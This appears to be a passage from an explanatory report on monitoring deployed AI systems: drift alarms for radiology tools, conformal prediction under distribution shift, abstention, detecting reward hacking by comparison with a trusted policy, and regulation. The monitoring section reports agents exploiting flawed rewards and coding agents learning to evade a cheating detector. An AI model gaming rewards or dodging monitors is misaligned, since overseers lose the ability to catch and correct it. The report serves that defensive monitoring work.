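An X-ray that is 3 standard deviations from average in one direction, 4 in another and average in the rest scores 25. The researchers resampled their data 1,000 times to set a threshold near the 90th percentile of these scores. By design, just under a tenth of the X-rays used to set the threshold exceed it. Most of the flagged X-rays had image quality problems that staff could correct.

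The same service monitors the output of commercial AI tools with a running total. Suppose a tool normally reports a finding in 10 per cent of patients, and staff want to know whether the odds of that finding have doubled, which would raise the rate to about 18 per cent. Each positive report adds ln(0.18/0.10), or about 0.60, and each negative one subtracts about 0.10. The total tends to stay low at the normal rate and climb at the higher one. Luis and colleagues adjusted the expected rate for age and sex, and used simulations to set an alarm level with about a 5 per cent chance of a false alarm. They found few such changes.

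The researchers also recorded how often radiology staff accepted the tools' findings. Acceptance stayed level at one site and rose at the other, which could mean that staff there had begun to trust the tools too readily. Staff who accept every finding no longer provide an independent check. Monitoring also depends on basic record-keeping. The system deleted raw data after 30 days, and the researchers collected the second site's data too late to analyse its inputs and outputs. Several of the researchers work for the company that makes the platform.

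### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction adds a range to each prediction, with a guaranteed chance of containing the true value. The simplest version has four steps:

1. Train a model, keeping n cases aside for calibration.
2. Record the size of the model's error on each calibration case.
3. Sort the errors from smallest to largest and take the one in position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, where α is the acceptable chance of a miss.
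4. Add this error to each new prediction, and subtract it, to get the range.

The growers set α at 10 per cent and take the 90th smallest error from 99 calibration nights in the greenhouse. If that error is 1.4 degrees, a forecast of 18 degrees becomes a range from 16.6 to 19.4 degrees.

The guarantee depends on exchangeability, meaning that the new case and the calibration cases are equally likely to have come in any order. The new error is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 100, so it has a 90 per cent chance of being among the 90 smallest. The model does not have to be accurate, although a bad model will have wide ranges. But the guarantee covers only the average. If one night in ten has frost, ranges that contain the truth on 94 per cent of mild nights and 50 per cent of frosty ones still average about 90 per cent.

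Distribution shift breaks exchangeability, and recent tests show how much this can matter. Lawal, Pasbanigoloojeh and Bilbis (2026), in *Benchmarking uncertainty quantification for engineering regression under graded distribution shift*, used seven engineering datasets. *SteelAgent* (2026) covers predictions of steel strength, and *Calibration, Uncertainty Communication, and Deployment Readiness in CKD Risk Prediction* (2026) covers the diagnosis of kidney disease, where the method gives a set of possible diagnoses instead of a range:

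| Test | Target | Familiar conditions | Changed conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Engineering, three conformal methods | 95% | 96% | 48–75% |
| Steel, with a whole data source held out | 90% | 91% | As low as 38% |
| Kidney disease, in a different patient group | 90% | 80–98% | 21–25% |

One of the engineering datasets came from a cheap air-quality sensor beside an Italian road. Models trained on data from March to November 2004 estimated carbon monoxide levels for the following winter. Coverage fell to between 71 and 92 per cent, depending on the method, yet no input had more than 1.6 per cent of its winter readings outside the earlier range. Winter and the sensor's ageing had changed how the readings related to carbon monoxide levels, and a detector that checks only for unusual readings could easily miss that change.

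The choice of calibration cases can affect coverage even without a shift. Lawal and colleagues tested predictions of how long jet engines would last. When they calibrated with readings from engines the model had trained on, coverage on new engines fell by 2 to 6 percentage points, because the model's errors were smaller on familiar engines than on new ones.

Once true values arrive, operators can check how often the ranges contain them. With a 90 per cent target, the ranges should contain the true value in about 90 of 100 independent cases, give or take three. *SteelAgent* suggests this kind of monitoring but does not establish its false-alarm rate.

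### Abstention and second sensors

A system can also decline to answer. Lawal and colleagues tested a conformal method that predicts a range of values for each case. It gives more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new one, and abstains when too few do. Under the largest shifts, it abstained on an average of 85 per cent of cases. For the air-quality sensor, it abstained on 68 per cent, and its ranges contained the true value in 95 per cent of the rest. For concrete older than any in the training data, it answered only 3 per cent of cases, and its ranges contained the true value in 67 per cent of those.

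Abstention is safe only if something else can take over. A hospital that can review 100 cases a day cannot rely on a model that abstains on 850 out of 1,000. A greenhouse could fall back on an ordinary thermostat. A human fallback can also be wrong, as Waymo's remote assistant was about the school bus.

A second sensor can reveal errors that a model cannot detect from the first. Suppose the growers put another thermometer on the far benches and subtract the usual difference between the two places. If each instrument has an independent, normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 0.5 degrees, the readings will differ by more than 2.1 degrees about three times in 1,000. With hourly readings, an alarm set at that threshold would go off falsely about once a fortnight. The six-degree gap that opens when the heater warms only its own thermometer would nearly always trigger it.

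The comparison shows that something is wrong but not which thermometer is accurate. It also misses errors that the instruments share, such as drift in the same direction as they age.

### Comparing a policy with a trusted one

Pan and colleagues proposed a similar comparison for policies after finding that larger models could suddenly start to exploit a flawed reward. A detector receives one trusted policy, which people have checked and found acceptable, though not optimal. It must classify other policies as acceptable or problematic without access to their true reward.

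The researchers built the task from 74 policies of different sizes for their traffic and epidemic simulations. One of them labelled each policy by its true reward and left out the ambiguous ones. Their baseline detectors run the unknown policy and, at regular intervals, compare its probabilities for each action with those of the trusted policy in the same situation. A large distance suggests that the trusted policy would have acted differently. The table gives the AUROC for two ways of summarising these distances over a run:

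| Task and flaw in the reward | Policies (problematic) | Average distance | Range of distances |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highway merge, wrong weight | 10 (7) | 0.810 | 0.762 |
| Highway merge, speed measured in too few places | 16 (9) | 0.746 | 0.571 |
| Highway merge, average speed in place of journey time | 23 (7) | 0.554 | 0.714 |
| Road bottleneck, wrong weight | 12 (9) | 0.889 | 0.741 |
| Epidemic, political cost left out | 13 (6) | 0.595 | 0.881 |

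Each detector did well on some tasks but little better than guessing on at least one other, and a developer would not know in advance which to use. The samples are also tiny. The first row has only 21 pairs of one problematic and one acceptable policy, so a score of 0.810 means the detector ranked 17 of the pairs correctly.

A more basic weakness of the approach is that a better policy also acts differently from the trusted one. Later detectors look for other signs. *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025) describes one that looks for unusual patterns in the reward, such as sudden jumps, and another that alerts when an expected correlation falls by more than 0.5. The first sets its threshold at the 90th percentile of scores in its training data, so about a tenth of similar runs would trigger it.

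### When the monitor becomes a target

One objection to monitoring is that the monitored number is another proxy, so optimisation will corrupt it too. Pan and colleagues accept this for detectors used in training, and say that these detectors must withstand policies that learn to evade them. One agent in the apple-collecting experiment learned to evade a detector.

The effect of penalising a model for cheating depends on how the cheating is detected. *HackTrace* (2026) reports that coding agents penalised for cheating evaded a detector based on the wording of their output. A detector based on the model's internal activity kept working and gave the lowest rate of cheating. The paper leaves for future work any tests against agents that actively adapt to the detector.

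Keeping a monitor out of the reward removes the most direct pressure on a model to evade it, but developers can still accidentally select a faulty version that the monitor misses. Suppose a monitor catches a faulty version 80 per cent of the time, and a team responds to each alarm by retraining without fixing the cause. If the results are independent, at least one of ten faulty versions has an 89 per cent chance of passing, and the team might well release it.

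The objection is therefore a good reason to separate the uses of a measure, but not to stop monitoring. Developers can use one detector during training and keep another for audits. They can also have people review a random sample of cases, including those that triggered no alarm, and require an explanation for each alarm before retraining.

### Rules and standards

The European Union's AI Act imposes several of these duties for high-risk systems. Under Article 15, developers of systems that keep learning after release must eliminate or reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later inputs. Article 72 requires providers to collect and analyse performance data throughout a system's life, and Article 26 requires organisations to monitor the high-risk systems they use. These duties have not yet taken effect. An amendment in force since July 2026 moved the start date to 2 December 2027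 for listed uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices.

The US FDA's guidance on predetermined change control plans, finalised in December 2024, lets manufacturers seek advance approval for changes to a medical model. A plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will develop and test them, and assesses their risks. Once the plan is approved, the manufacturer can retrain the model within its limits without a new application for each update. A change outside the plan may need a new review.

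ISO 21448, a 2022 international standard for road vehicles, covers hazards that arise when nothing has broken. For example, a car whose camera and computer work as designed may still fail to recognise a closed lane. The standard sorts situations by whether they are hazardous and whether developers know about them. Under the standard, developers should reduce the risk from known hazards and search for unknown ones before and after release. They set and justify their own criteria for acceptable risk.

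There is little evidence yet on how well organisations do this. *Clinical AI Beyond Development*, a review of medical AI, found limited direct evidence of how they monitor, adapt and retire models. In *State of the AI*, Cook, Klug and colleagues (2026) describe how the Mayo Clinic monitored 17 radiology algorithms and note that few such reports exist.
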